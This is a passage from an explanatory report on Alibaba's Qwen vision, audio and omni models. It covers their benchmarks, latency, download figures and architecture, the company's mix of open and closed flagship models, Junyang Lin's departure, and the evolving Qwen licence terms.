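Developers who switch from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL have to adjust software that uses the model to locate objects or click on buttons. Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 for images of any size. The horizontal middle of a 1,920-pixel-wide screenshot is at about 960 in Qwen2.5-VL and 500 in Qwen3-VL.

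### Documents and video

Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL both had a lot of training in reading documents. For Qwen2.5-VL, the team represented whole pages as HTML, with the position of each paragraph, table, chart and formula, and generated a million charts. For Qwen3-VL, the team collected 3 million PDFs from the web and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to transcribe them region by region. Qwen3-VL can read 39 languages in images, up from about a dozen, and in the team's own test it read 32 of them with more than 70% accuracy.

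The scores below are for the instruct versions of the Qwen models and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with written reasoning. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 95.7 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 92.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 87.3 | 79.1 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
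| OCRBench v2 (English text in images) | 56.3 | 56.3 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 54.3 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 58.6 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| Video-MME (video without subtitles) | 65.1 | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 85.1 |

Model size matters little for finding a fact on a single page. On DocVQA, the 2B model scores within four points of the largest model, which is more than a hundred times its size. The gap is much wider on MMLongBench-Doc, which asks about documents with many pages, where the 2B model scores 31.6 and the largest scores 57.0. On the harder CharXiv questions, which require reasoning about scientific charts, the scores are 26.8 and 62.1. A company could reasonably use the 2B model to extract totals from invoices, but would need a larger one to answer questions about a long contract.

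Qwen's lead over Gemini on documents may partly come from how the tests mark answers. Gemini scored only 62.6 on ChartQA with little written reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 59.7 even with a lot of it. Both models do well on harder visual questions, so they are unlikely to have misread two charts in five. ChartQA's scoring may have rejected some correct answers because of their format.

In video, Qwen3-VL-8B roughly matched the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It scored 58.0 to the older model's 47.3 on LVBench, a test of long videos, and 71.4 to 73.3 on Video-MME. The test conditions favoured Qwen over closed models, because the Qwen team gave its own models up to 2,048 frames per video, Gemini 512, GPT-5 256 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only 100. Gemini and GPT-5 still beat the largest Qwen3-VL on Video-MME.

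### From Qwen2-Audio to Qwen2.5-Omni

Qwen2-Audio, from 2024, accepts sound and text but answers only in text. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu et al., 2024) describes two ways of using it. In voice chat, the user speaks to the model. In audio analysis, the user supplies a recording and asks about it in writing or speech. Users don't need to change a setting to switch between the two, and the model can pick out a spoken request from a recording that also contains other voices and background noise.

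Software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each of 128 frequency bands is from moment to moment. An audio encoder then turns the spectrogram into tokens, each covering 40 milliseconds, so one second of sound becomes 25 tokens.

Qwen2-Audio was much better at recognising speech than at answering spoken questions. It solved 18.4% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when the Qwen team read them out. The text model Qwen2-7B solved 82.3% of the written versions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, released in March 2025, solved 85.4% of the spoken problems, and it scored 65.6 on spoken questions from MMLU, compared with 33.2 for Qwen2-Audio.

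Qwen2.5-Omni accepts text, images, sound and video, and can produce speech. It has two main parts. The Thinker, a language model that started from Qwen2.5, produces the answer as text. It uses the vision encoder from Qwen2.5-VL and an audio encoder that started from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The Talker, a smaller model, turns the answer into speech while the Thinker is still generating the text. For a video with sound, the software divides both tracks into two-second pieces and alternates them, so that the picture and sound from the same moment stay close together.

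The Talker receives both the words of the answer and the Thinker's internal representation of them. It needs the representation because speech has to begin before the sentence is complete, and the tone may depend on what comes next. It also needs the words because the representation mainly encodes meaning, so words that sound different, such as "big" and "large", can have similar representations.

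The Talker outputs a series of sound codes, which another network converts into a sound wave. That network works in blocks and looks one block ahead, so it can't produce the first sound until the Talker has generated some of what follows.

### How Qwen3-Omni produces speech

In September 2025 the team released Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, with a new design for faster speech:

1. As the user speaks, an audio encoder processes the sound piece by piece. The team trained this encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. Each token covers 80 milliseconds, twice as much as before.
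2. The Thinker, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, writes the answer one token at a time.
3. The Talker, with 3 billion parameters of which 0.3 billion are active, takes the text as it arrives and predicts the first code for the next 80 milliseconds of speech.
4. A network of 80 million parameters predicts the remaining codes for the same 80 milliseconds. These add finer detail to the voice.
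5. A last network turns the codes into sound straight away, using only what came before.

The model can process 40 minutes of audio because each token covers a longer stretch of sound. At 12.5 tokens a second, 40 minutes takes 30,000 tokens, which just fits into the 32,768-token sequences of the last training phase. At Qwen2.5-Omni's 25 tokens a second, only about 22 minutes would fit.

The Talker now receives only the text itself and features from any sound or images in the conversation, and no longer receives the Thinker's internal representation of the text. A developer can therefore change the text before the model speaks it, for example by using a safety filter to remove a sentence or a search tool to add a fact.

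Qwen3-Omni can process speech in 19 languages and generate it in 10. The table gives each model's word error rate, which is the share of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds. A lower rate is better. GPT-4o-Transcribe is OpenAI's paid transcription service.

| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o-Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear recordings (English) | 1.6 | 1.74 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
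| LibriSpeech, harder recordings (English) | 3.6 | 3.45 | 2.48 | 3.75 |
| Common Voice (English) | 8.6 | 7.61 | 6.05 | 10.01 |
| Common Voice (Chinese) | 6.9 | 5.13 | 4.31 | 9.84 |
| Fleurs, average of 19 languages | – | 14.04 | 5.33 | 4.48 |

Qwen3-Omni made its biggest improvement outside English and Chinese, although OpenAI's service remained slightly better across the 19 languages. The thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, which writes out its reasoning, made nearly twice as many transcription errors as the instruct version on both LibriSpeech tests. The team suspects that reasoning makes the model more likely to invent words.

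Qwen3-Omni is weak on long video. It scored 50.2 on LVBench, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the vision model of the same size, scored 62.5. The team blames Qwen3-Omni's shorter context window and its limited ability to handle positions beyond those used in training.

### How long users wait for an answer

In conversation, people notice the delay before the first sound. The Qwen team calculates a minimum of 234 milliseconds for Qwen3-Omni when the input is speech:

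72 (processing the input) + 88 (first text token) + 57 (first speech code) + 14 (remaining codes) + 3 (sound wave) = 234

With video input, the model takes at least 547 milliseconds to start speaking. It then needs about 38 milliseconds to generate each 80 milliseconds of audio, so it can produce speech without gaps.

These figures are for one user at a time. In the team's own measurements with six users at once, the total delay rises to 1,172 milliseconds for speech and 2,284 for video. This contradicts the team's statement that delays in the Thinker and Talker "remain largely unaffected under high concurrency". The model can still speak without gaps, but each user waits more than a second for it to start.

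Outside measurements also show that Qwen3-Omni starts speaking much sooner than Qwen2.5-Omni. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni took about 13 seconds to start speaking and needed two seconds of computing for every second of speech. Qwen3-Omni started after 702 milliseconds through Alibaba's cloud service. That service runs a separate version, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, on servers that Alibaba has tuned for it, so people who run the downloadable model themselves may wait longer. The tutorial's vLLM setup couldn't measure that delay because it ran only the Thinker, which doesn't produce speech.

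### Did images and sound weaken the text skills?

A model with a fixed number of parameters might lose some text ability when it also learns about images and sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored lower than the text model Qwen2.5-7B on all ten text benchmarks the team reported, including MMLU-Pro (47.0 versus 56.3) and HumanEval (78.7 versus 84.8).

The team claims that Qwen3-Omni avoids any such loss, and it ran a controlled experiment to check. It pretrained a text model, a vision model and an Omni model, all 30B-A3B in size. The Omni model had the same text and image data as the other two, plus sound and video with sound. On the 13 text benchmarks, the Omni base model scored higher than the text model on seven, lower on five and the same on one. Most differences were under two points. The experiment supports the claim for pretraining, at least at this size.

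The finished models are less even. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct scored lower than the text model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on 10 of 11 text benchmarks:

| Text benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| GPQA | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| IFEval | 84.7 | 81.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 86.0 | 80.6 |

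Most of the losses are small, but the 14-point loss on logic puzzles is large. Since the base models were about equal, the difference probably comes from instruction training, which in the Omni model has to cover speech and images as well as text. Someone who needs only text is therefore better off with the text model.

Qwen3-VL lost less of its text skill, which the team took several steps to protect. A third of the examples in its first stage of instruction training contained only text, and the distillation stage used only text. The team also weighted training examples based on the square root of their length, so a text 100 times as long should count about 10 times as much. This is a compromise between counting every example equally, which gives a short caption as much influence as a long document, and counting every token equally, which lets the long document dominate.

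*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes the largest model as better than its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. However, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct outscored the July 2025 text model on only 5 of 17. It was ahead in competition mathematics and coding, and usually one to three points behind elsewhere.

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model, beat Qwen3-1.7B, the closest text model, on 15 of the 17 benchmarks. It scored 22.2 to 10.6 on AIME 2025 and 49.0 to 42.3 on MMLU-Pro. The text model dates from April 2025, so the gains probably come from newer training methods rather than from training on images.

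### Qwen3.5-Omni as an online service

With the next Omni model, Alibaba did not follow its earlier practice of releasing weights. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, Plus and Flash, and says that the public can use them through Alibaba's API. Alibaba did not offer either for download at launch, so neither added to Qwen's total on Hugging Face.

Qwen3.5-Omni has hundreds of billions of parameters and a 256,000-token context window. The team again doubled the length of audio each token covers, to 160 milliseconds, so ten hours of sound takes 225,000 tokens and fits in the window. The Plus version recognises speech in 113 languages and dialects and produces it in 36. The calculated delay for speech input is 435 milliseconds for Plus and 235 for Flash, about the same as for Qwen3-Omni.

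The Talker now also skips and mispronounces fewer words. Text and speech advance at different rates, and in Qwen3-Omni they ran on separate tracks that could drift apart. Qwen3.5-Omni puts both on one track and follows a simple rule in training. At any point in the answer,

speech tokens so far / text tokens so far ≤ speech tokens in total / text tokens in total

For example, if a sentence has 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens, at most 20 speech tokens can have appeared by the fourth text token. This keeps the speech from getting ahead of the text in both fast and slow languages.

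### How much the vision models add to Qwen's lead

Seven vision models appear in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists of May 2026, with 395 million downloads between them. That is 30% of the downloads of all the Qwen models listed.

| Model | Downloads by 23 May 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 30.2 |
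| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 3.5 |

The audio models aren't on Lambert and Brand's lists, although their rules allow models that accept sound. Unless they left these models out for a reason other than low downloads, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had at most 30.2 million downloads each, and Qwen3-Omni had at most 15.5 million.

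Qwen has no close rival in vision on these lists. Microsoft's two Florence-2 models together had 32.6 million downloads, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct had 17.9 million, and Google's Gemma 3 12B, which also accepts images, had 17.2 million. Qwen would have a large lead even without Qwen3-VL-2B.

Qwen would still lead overall without its seven vision models. The other Qwen models on the lists had about 922 million downloads, compared with 537 million for all of Meta's Llama models.

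The vision models' share of the 700 million downloads counted in January was also smaller than 30%, because Qwen3-VL-2B came out only in the autumn. If its 206.8 million downloads had come at a steady rate from mid-October, about 80 million would have come by 9 January. The true number was probably lower, since Qwen's monthly downloads rose by three quarters between December and February. Without this model, the vision models' share is 17%, which is probably closer to their share in January.

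Qwen3-VL downloads are unusually concentrated in the 2B model. In the previous generation, downloads were split fairly evenly between the 3B vision model, with 80.0 million, and the 7B, with 64.6 million. Neither Qwen3-VL-4B nor Qwen3-VL-8B made the top ten in its size class, so the 4B had at most 39.4 million downloads and the 8B at most 30.2 million. The 2B therefore had at least five times as many downloads as either, although both larger models are clearly better and the 4B runs on ordinary gaming cards.

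The uneven downloads are more likely to come from a few programs or services repeatedly requesting the 2B model than from people choosing between the three models. If people were choosing on quality and memory, the downloads should be more evenly spread. The 2B model is an obvious choice for automated tests because it is the smallest with the Qwen3-VL design and can represent the larger ones. Lambert and Brand's figures don't show who makes the requests.

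Some of the demand may be genuine. The 2B model reads simple documents almost as well as the largest one, and a company that processes millions of receipts would want the cheapest model that works. The 2B model may also attract people who don't need images. It is only slightly larger than Qwen3-1.7B, scores higher on most text benchmarks, and, unlike that model, always answers directly.

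## The largest models and the ones Alibaba kept closed

Qwen's download lead comes from models with fewer than 50 billion parameters. Other developers are ahead in the larger size classes. The table adds up each developer's entries in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists of the ten most downloaded models in each class.

| Size class | Qwen (millions) | Leading rival (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 185.9 | Google, 54.0 |
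| 1–5B | 681.4 | Meta, 163.0 |
| 7–9B | 291.6 | Meta, 267.9 |
| 10–50B | 111.0 | OpenAI, 68.3 |
| 50–100B | 28.1 | Meta, 47.9 |
| 100–250B | 15.4 | OpenAI, 37.8 |
| Over 250B | 3.8 | DeepSeek, 71.3 |

Lambert and Brand write that Qwen lacks a significant lead only above 250B parameters. They give DeepSeek 47% of all tracked downloads in that class, and Qwen 44% of those below 10B. But their lists also show Qwen behind Meta between 50B and 100B, and behind OpenAI and Mistral between 100B and 250B. The lists include only the top ten models in each class, but Qwen would need at least seven more models with downloads just under the cutoff to catch OpenAI in the 100–250B class.

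By late May 2026, DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads and Qwen3-235B-A22B had 4.4 million. R1 is three months older, but it also averaged more downloads per month, about 1.5 million compared with 0.3 million for the Qwen model. The two also differed in use, with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 processing up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens that OpenRouter recorded in June 2025.

Qwen's download total above 250B parameters is low partly because it had few models of that size. Until February 2026, the only one in its main open-weight series was the 480B version of Qwen3-Coder. Alibaba then released a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which did well. After 90 days it had 5.9 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class had at the same age. On the same measure, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 9.6, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 7.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 1.

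### How Qwen3-Next cut the cost of long inputs

Qwen3.5 inherited its design from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an experimental model that the Qwen team released in September 2025 to make long inputs cheaper.

With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens and doubles the stored keys and values. Qwen3-Next uses ordinary attention in only 12 of its 48 layers. The other 36 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

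A Gated DeltaNet layer doesn't keep a list of earlier tokens. Each of its heads keeps a table of numbers, S, that never grows. For each new token, the layer computes a key k and a value v and updates the table:

S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The factor α, between 0 and 1, fades the old contents. Sk is the value the table currently returns for this key, so the expression in brackets is the error in that value. The factor β sets how much of that error the layer corrects. If a meeting time changes from three o'clock to four partway through a text, the layer can overwrite the old value instead of adding the new one to it. To read from the table, the layer multiplies it by the current token's query.

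Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* describes linear attention as fast but weak at recall, and standard attention as slow and compute-intensive. Linear attention stores what it has read in a table of fixed size, which can't hold every detail of a long document. In the team's experiments, using three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, for every layer of standard attention worked better than using either type alone.

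The memory savings follow from the layer counts. Each standard attention layer in Qwen3-Next stores 2 sets of keys and values, 256 numbers wide. The formula for Qwen2.5's stored keys and values gives these figures for a text of 131,072 tokens at 16 bits:

| Model | Kilobytes per token | Gigabytes for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 262 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 193 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98 | 12.9 |
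| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 25 | 3.2 |

The Gated DeltaNet tables add only about 38 megabytes, whatever the length.

Qwen3-Next also activates a smaller share of its parameters for each token, about 3.7% compared with 11% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer has 512 experts, of which the gate selects 10, and the team brought back a shared expert that processes every token. The team had found that adding experts without activating more of them steadily improved training results. However, the model needs a lot of memory. Its 16-bit weights take up about 160 gigabytes, and Qwen's sample commands spread it over four chips.

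Another component predicts several tokens ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. The main model checks these predictions together and keeps those it accepts, so it doesn't have to read all its active weights again for every token.

### What the reported savings include

The team reports that Qwen3-Next took 9.3% as much compute to train as Qwen3-32B and outperformed it on most benchmarks. With inputs of 4,000 tokens, it processed the input nearly seven times as fast and generated answers nearly four times as fast. With inputs of over 32,000 tokens, it did both more than ten times as fast.

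These comparisons overstate the benefit of the new design, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model that uses about ten times as many parameters per token. Any mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would have a large advantage over it. Qwen3-Next also trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, which alone would reduce training compute to 42%.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a fairer comparison. Qwen3-Next needed less than 80% of that model's GPU hours but trained on only 42% as many tokens. If the figure was close to 80%, each training token took nearly twice as many GPU hours as in the older model, and the overall reduction would then have come from training on fewer tokens. That would be unsurprising, because most pretraining uses short texts, on which linear attention saves little compute.

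Qwen's model card compares Qwen3-Next with the July 2025 version of the 235B model, which has seven times as many active parameters:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.6 | 51.8 |
| TAU2-Retail (customer-service agent) | 57.3 | 74.6 |
| TAU2-Telecom (customer-service agent) | 13.2 | 32.5 |
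| RULER, 256,000 tokens | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | 80.3 | 84.5 |

Qwen3-Next comes close on knowledge and mathematics but is much worse as a customer-service agent. On the card's coding tests, it wins on LiveCodeBench but loses by 49.8 to 57.3 on Aider-Polyglot. The two models are about equal on long texts. The team used only 260 questions at each length, so a gap of two or three points means little. The smaller model's main advantage is that it reaches similar scores but costs much less to run.

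By May 2026, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct had 15.3 million downloads, second only to Llama 3.1 70B in its size class. Users have since moved to its successors. The model's page has shown 247,402 downloads in a month, well below its earlier monthly average of about 1.8 million.

### The Max and Plus models

The Qwen team gave away most of its models, but Alibaba usually kept the most capable ones for its cloud service. The table shows the main flagships since 2025.

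| Model | Launched | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | Jan. 2025 | Not published | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | Sept. 2025 | Over 1 trillion | Closed |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Feb. 2026 | 397 billion | Open |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Spring 2026 | Not published | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus | May and June 2026 | Not published | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Aug. 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Open, without image input |
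| Qwen4-Max | Nov. 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Closed |

Qwen2.5-Max is a mixture-of-experts model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. It ranked seventh overall on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, and first in mathematics and coding. Alibaba Cloud described the model as proprietary.

When Qwen3 came out in April 2025, Alibaba said that all its models were open source, as Fortune (2025) reported. That was true of the eight models released that day, but in September Alibaba added Qwen3-Max, which *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* lists as closed, alongside new open models for images and sound. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025).

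Qwen3.5 narrowed the gap between Alibaba's open and closed models in February 2026. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the base version of the open 397B model performs about as well as that of Qwen3-Max, with less than half the parameters. The open model also generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Compared with the finished Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Qwen3.5 scored much higher on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents at a computer's command line (52.5 to 22.5), and slightly lower on competition mathematics (91.3 to 93.3 on AIME 2026). Users who wanted to run a model of Qwen3-Max's quality themselves had to wait about five months.

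The largest models needed a lot of hardware. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the download at 807 gigabytes and compressed copies at 94 to 462 gigabytes.

Willison quotes Junyang Lin's explanation that Qwen3.5-Plus is the 397B model running on Alibaba's servers, with web search, a code interpreter and a context window of a million tokens instead of 256,000. So with Qwen3.5, Alibaba withheld extra features more than the model itself.

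That changed in the spring, when Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed and released the weights of the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a continuing shift from open to closed models and notes that Alibaba also began charging for access to its programming tool, Qwen Code. In Alibaba's own demonstration, Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours rewriting a piece of low-level code for an unfamiliar chip. It tested 432 versions and ended with one about ten times as fast as a standard implementation.

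### Why Alibaba sells some models and gives others away

Alibaba earns nothing when someone downloads a small Qwen model and runs it on a laptop, but it can earn money if that person later uses Alibaba's cloud because they need a larger model or don't want to maintain servers.

Alibaba's own pages promote its paid service, Alibaba Cloud Model Studio. On the card for the open 397B model, Qwen directs "users seeking managed, scalable inference without infrastructure maintenance" to the service and recommends Qwen3.5-Plus as a hosted version with "more production features". For Qwen2.5-Max, which nobody could download, Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen2.5-Max Secures Top Rankings in Chatbot Arena* pointed developers and businesses to the same service and promoted its performance and low cost. TNW reports that Alibaba also uses its cloud to spread its open models in Southeast Asia and Africa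 and wants to charge their heaviest users.

Withholding the weights also protects those sales from other cloud companies. If Alibaba releases a large model under a permissive licence, a competitor that didn't pay to train it can host it and charge less. Releasing small models is less risky because many customers can run them on their own machines and would never have rented them.

Alibaba loses very few downloads by keeping its largest Qwen models closed. If Qwen had matched DeepSeek's 71.3 million downloads in the largest class, total downloads for the Qwen models on Lambert and Brand's lists would have been only about 5% higher. Alibaba can therefore remain the most downloaded developer while selling its best model.

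Alibaba may also have political reasons for keeping models closed. In August 2026, TNW reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Such limits would make it harder to publish a flagship model's weights, since anyone abroad could download them.

### Junyang Lin's departure

Lin, the technical lead behind most of these releases, resigned on 3 March 2026, a day after the team released four small Qwen3.5 models. He announced it on X in the early hours of 4 March, Beijing time, writing "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

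Alibaba's management had not expected Lin's departure, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* KrASIA reported that chief executive Eddie Wu addressed the Qwen staff at an emergency meeting around noon that day. Yu Bowen, who led post-training, left at the same time. Lin was the third senior departure from Alibaba's AI operation that year, according to *Qwen AI Head Quits* (Zhang, 2026).

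Recode China AI attributes Lin's exit to a team reorganisation, competition for resources and pressure to make money from the models. If so, the dispute was partly about how to balance research and sales. Lin has since founded an AI company with money from Tencent.

Wu accepted the resignation on 5 March. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), Alibaba said it would keep its open-source strategy, spend more on AI research and recruit more staff.

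Alibaba has kept that promise for small and medium-sized models, but only partly for the largest. The flagships it released over the next few months, from Qwen3.6-Plus to Qwen3.7-Max, were all closed. Lin's departure can't fully explain this, since Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while he led the team.

### Qwen3.8 and Qwen4

In the summer of 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a flagship model after all. It previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open model, and said the weights would follow. Quartz called Qwen3.8-Max the first model of this scale that Alibaba had planned to open. The cloud version launched on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and the weights came out on 12 August.

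*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that, unlike the cloud service, the downloadable weights handle only text and lack the million-token context window. They also come with a custom licence that requires model-hosting businesses with over $50 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Alibaba. Two days later, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B with all its features, including image input.

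Few people can run Qwen3.8-Max themselves. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 1.2 terabytes, which would fill fifteen 80-gigabyte chips. Other cloud companies are the main users of a download this large, and the licence lets Alibaba demand terms from the biggest of them. Releasing the model this way therefore put less of Alibaba's cloud business at risk than one might expect from an open release.

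On 26 August the team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which previews the next Qwen architecture and activates 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters, according to *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026).

Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, again with 2.4 trillion parameters but with closed weights. Stan gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. In published coding results, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus scored 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

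钛媒体's launch-day report, *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, says Alibaba will release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models as open source, one after another. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December under the Apache 2.0 licence. It accepts text, images and video, and can process more than a million tokens. TechNode reports that the model combines linear attention with sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Users can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off.

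Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters for the model, more than the "35B" in its name. The "35B" covers the main language model, and much of the rest probably belongs to its n-gram embeddings, tables with entries for short sequences of tokens as well as single ones. *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), from Taiwan's 自由時報, reported that a compressed copy can run on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, 57 billion parameters would take about 28 gigabytes, so users would have to compress the model further or keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. The n-gram tables are suited to ordinary memory because the model reads only a few entries for each token.

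Alibaba could still release Qwen4-Max's weights later, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max after nine days. But it had announced the Qwen3.8-Max release in advance, and for Qwen4 it has promised weights only for the smaller models.

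## The licences, from restricted terms to Apache 2.0 and back

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence limits what they may do with it. Since 2023 Alibaba has released Qwen weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and under at least five licences of its own, the strictest of which allow only research.

### The first licences

Alibaba released the first Qwen weights under the *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* of 3 August 2023. It used the same licence for Qwen1.5-110B in April 2024 and Qwen2-72B-Instruct in June 2024. People could use, change and redistribute the models free of charge, but they needed Alibaba's permission for any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users.

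The threshold counts everyone who uses the product, not just those who use its AI features. A messaging app with 150 million users would need permission even to add a small spam filter based on Qwen. The licence sets no price and no deadline for a reply, so Alibaba could set any terms or refuse.

Another condition, which affected far more people, barred anyone from using the models or their output to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Qwen. A student who trained a small Llama model on answers from Qwen-7B, for example, would have broken the licence.

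Alibaba Cloud's research licence was stricter still. The *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) is dated 30 November, the day Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B came out. It allows only non-commercial use, which it defines as "for research or evaluation purposes only". That is narrower than the everyday meaning, since it would exclude a charity's free advice chatbot even if the charity made no money from it.

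### Three sets of terms for Qwen2.5

Alibaba rewrote its main licence for the Qwen2.5 release in September 2024. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024), which came with Qwen2.5-72B, kept the threshold of 100 million users but dropped the ban on improving other models. Developers could now train a competing model on Qwen's output, but if they released it, they had to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation.

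Most of the smaller models had Apache 2.0 licences, with one exception in the middle of the range:

| Qwen2.5 size | Licence | Free commercial use | Downloads of the instruct model by 23 May 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 42.9 |
| 1.5B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 175.0 |
| 3B | Qwen Research | No | 89.4 |
| 7B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 133.8 |
| 14B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 37.6 |
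| 32B | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 22.2 |
| 72B | Qwen | Up to 100 million monthly users | 6.7 |

A start-up could therefore sell a product based on the 1.5B or the 7B, but it needed Alibaba's permission to sell one based on the 3B. The Qwen team had added the 3B for mobile apps, so Alibaba may have wanted phone and app makers to pay for it.

The vision models followed the same pattern. According to *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek*, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was free for non-commercial use only, the 7B had an Apache 2.0 licence, and the 72B was free for developers with fewer than 100 million monthly users.

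Alibaba also tightened the terms of at least one model. Its edit on Hugging Face, *Update LICENSE*, replaced the Apache 2.0 text with the Qwen licence.

### Apache 2.0 for every Qwen3 model

With Qwen3, Alibaba dropped these distinctions. "All our open-weight models are licensed under Apache 2.0", Qwen wrote on the series' GitHub page. These included Qwen3-235B-A22B, three times the size of the 72B models that had a user threshold, and Qwen3-4B, the closest replacement for the non-commercial 3B. The change didn't apply to Qwen3-Max, which wasn't available for download.

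Under Apache 2.0, a company of any size can use a model commercially, modify it, sell the result and keep its changes secret. If it passes the model on, it has to include the licence, mark the files it changed and keep the existing copyright notices. It can add its own terms to its modifications.

A user who sues anyone for infringement by a model or its output loses all rights under the Qwen licence. Under Apache 2.0, the user loses only the patent licence, and only for filing a patent suit. The Qwen licence also requires users to defend and compensate Alibaba if their use of the model leads to a claim by someone else. Apache 2.0 requires something similar only from those who offer their own customers a warranty or other extra promises.

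Disputes over the Qwen licence go to the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, under Chinese law. Apache 2.0 doesn't name a court or a country. Most software companies' lawyers also know it already, while they have to read and approve a custom licence before the company uses it.

### How Meta's Llama licence compares

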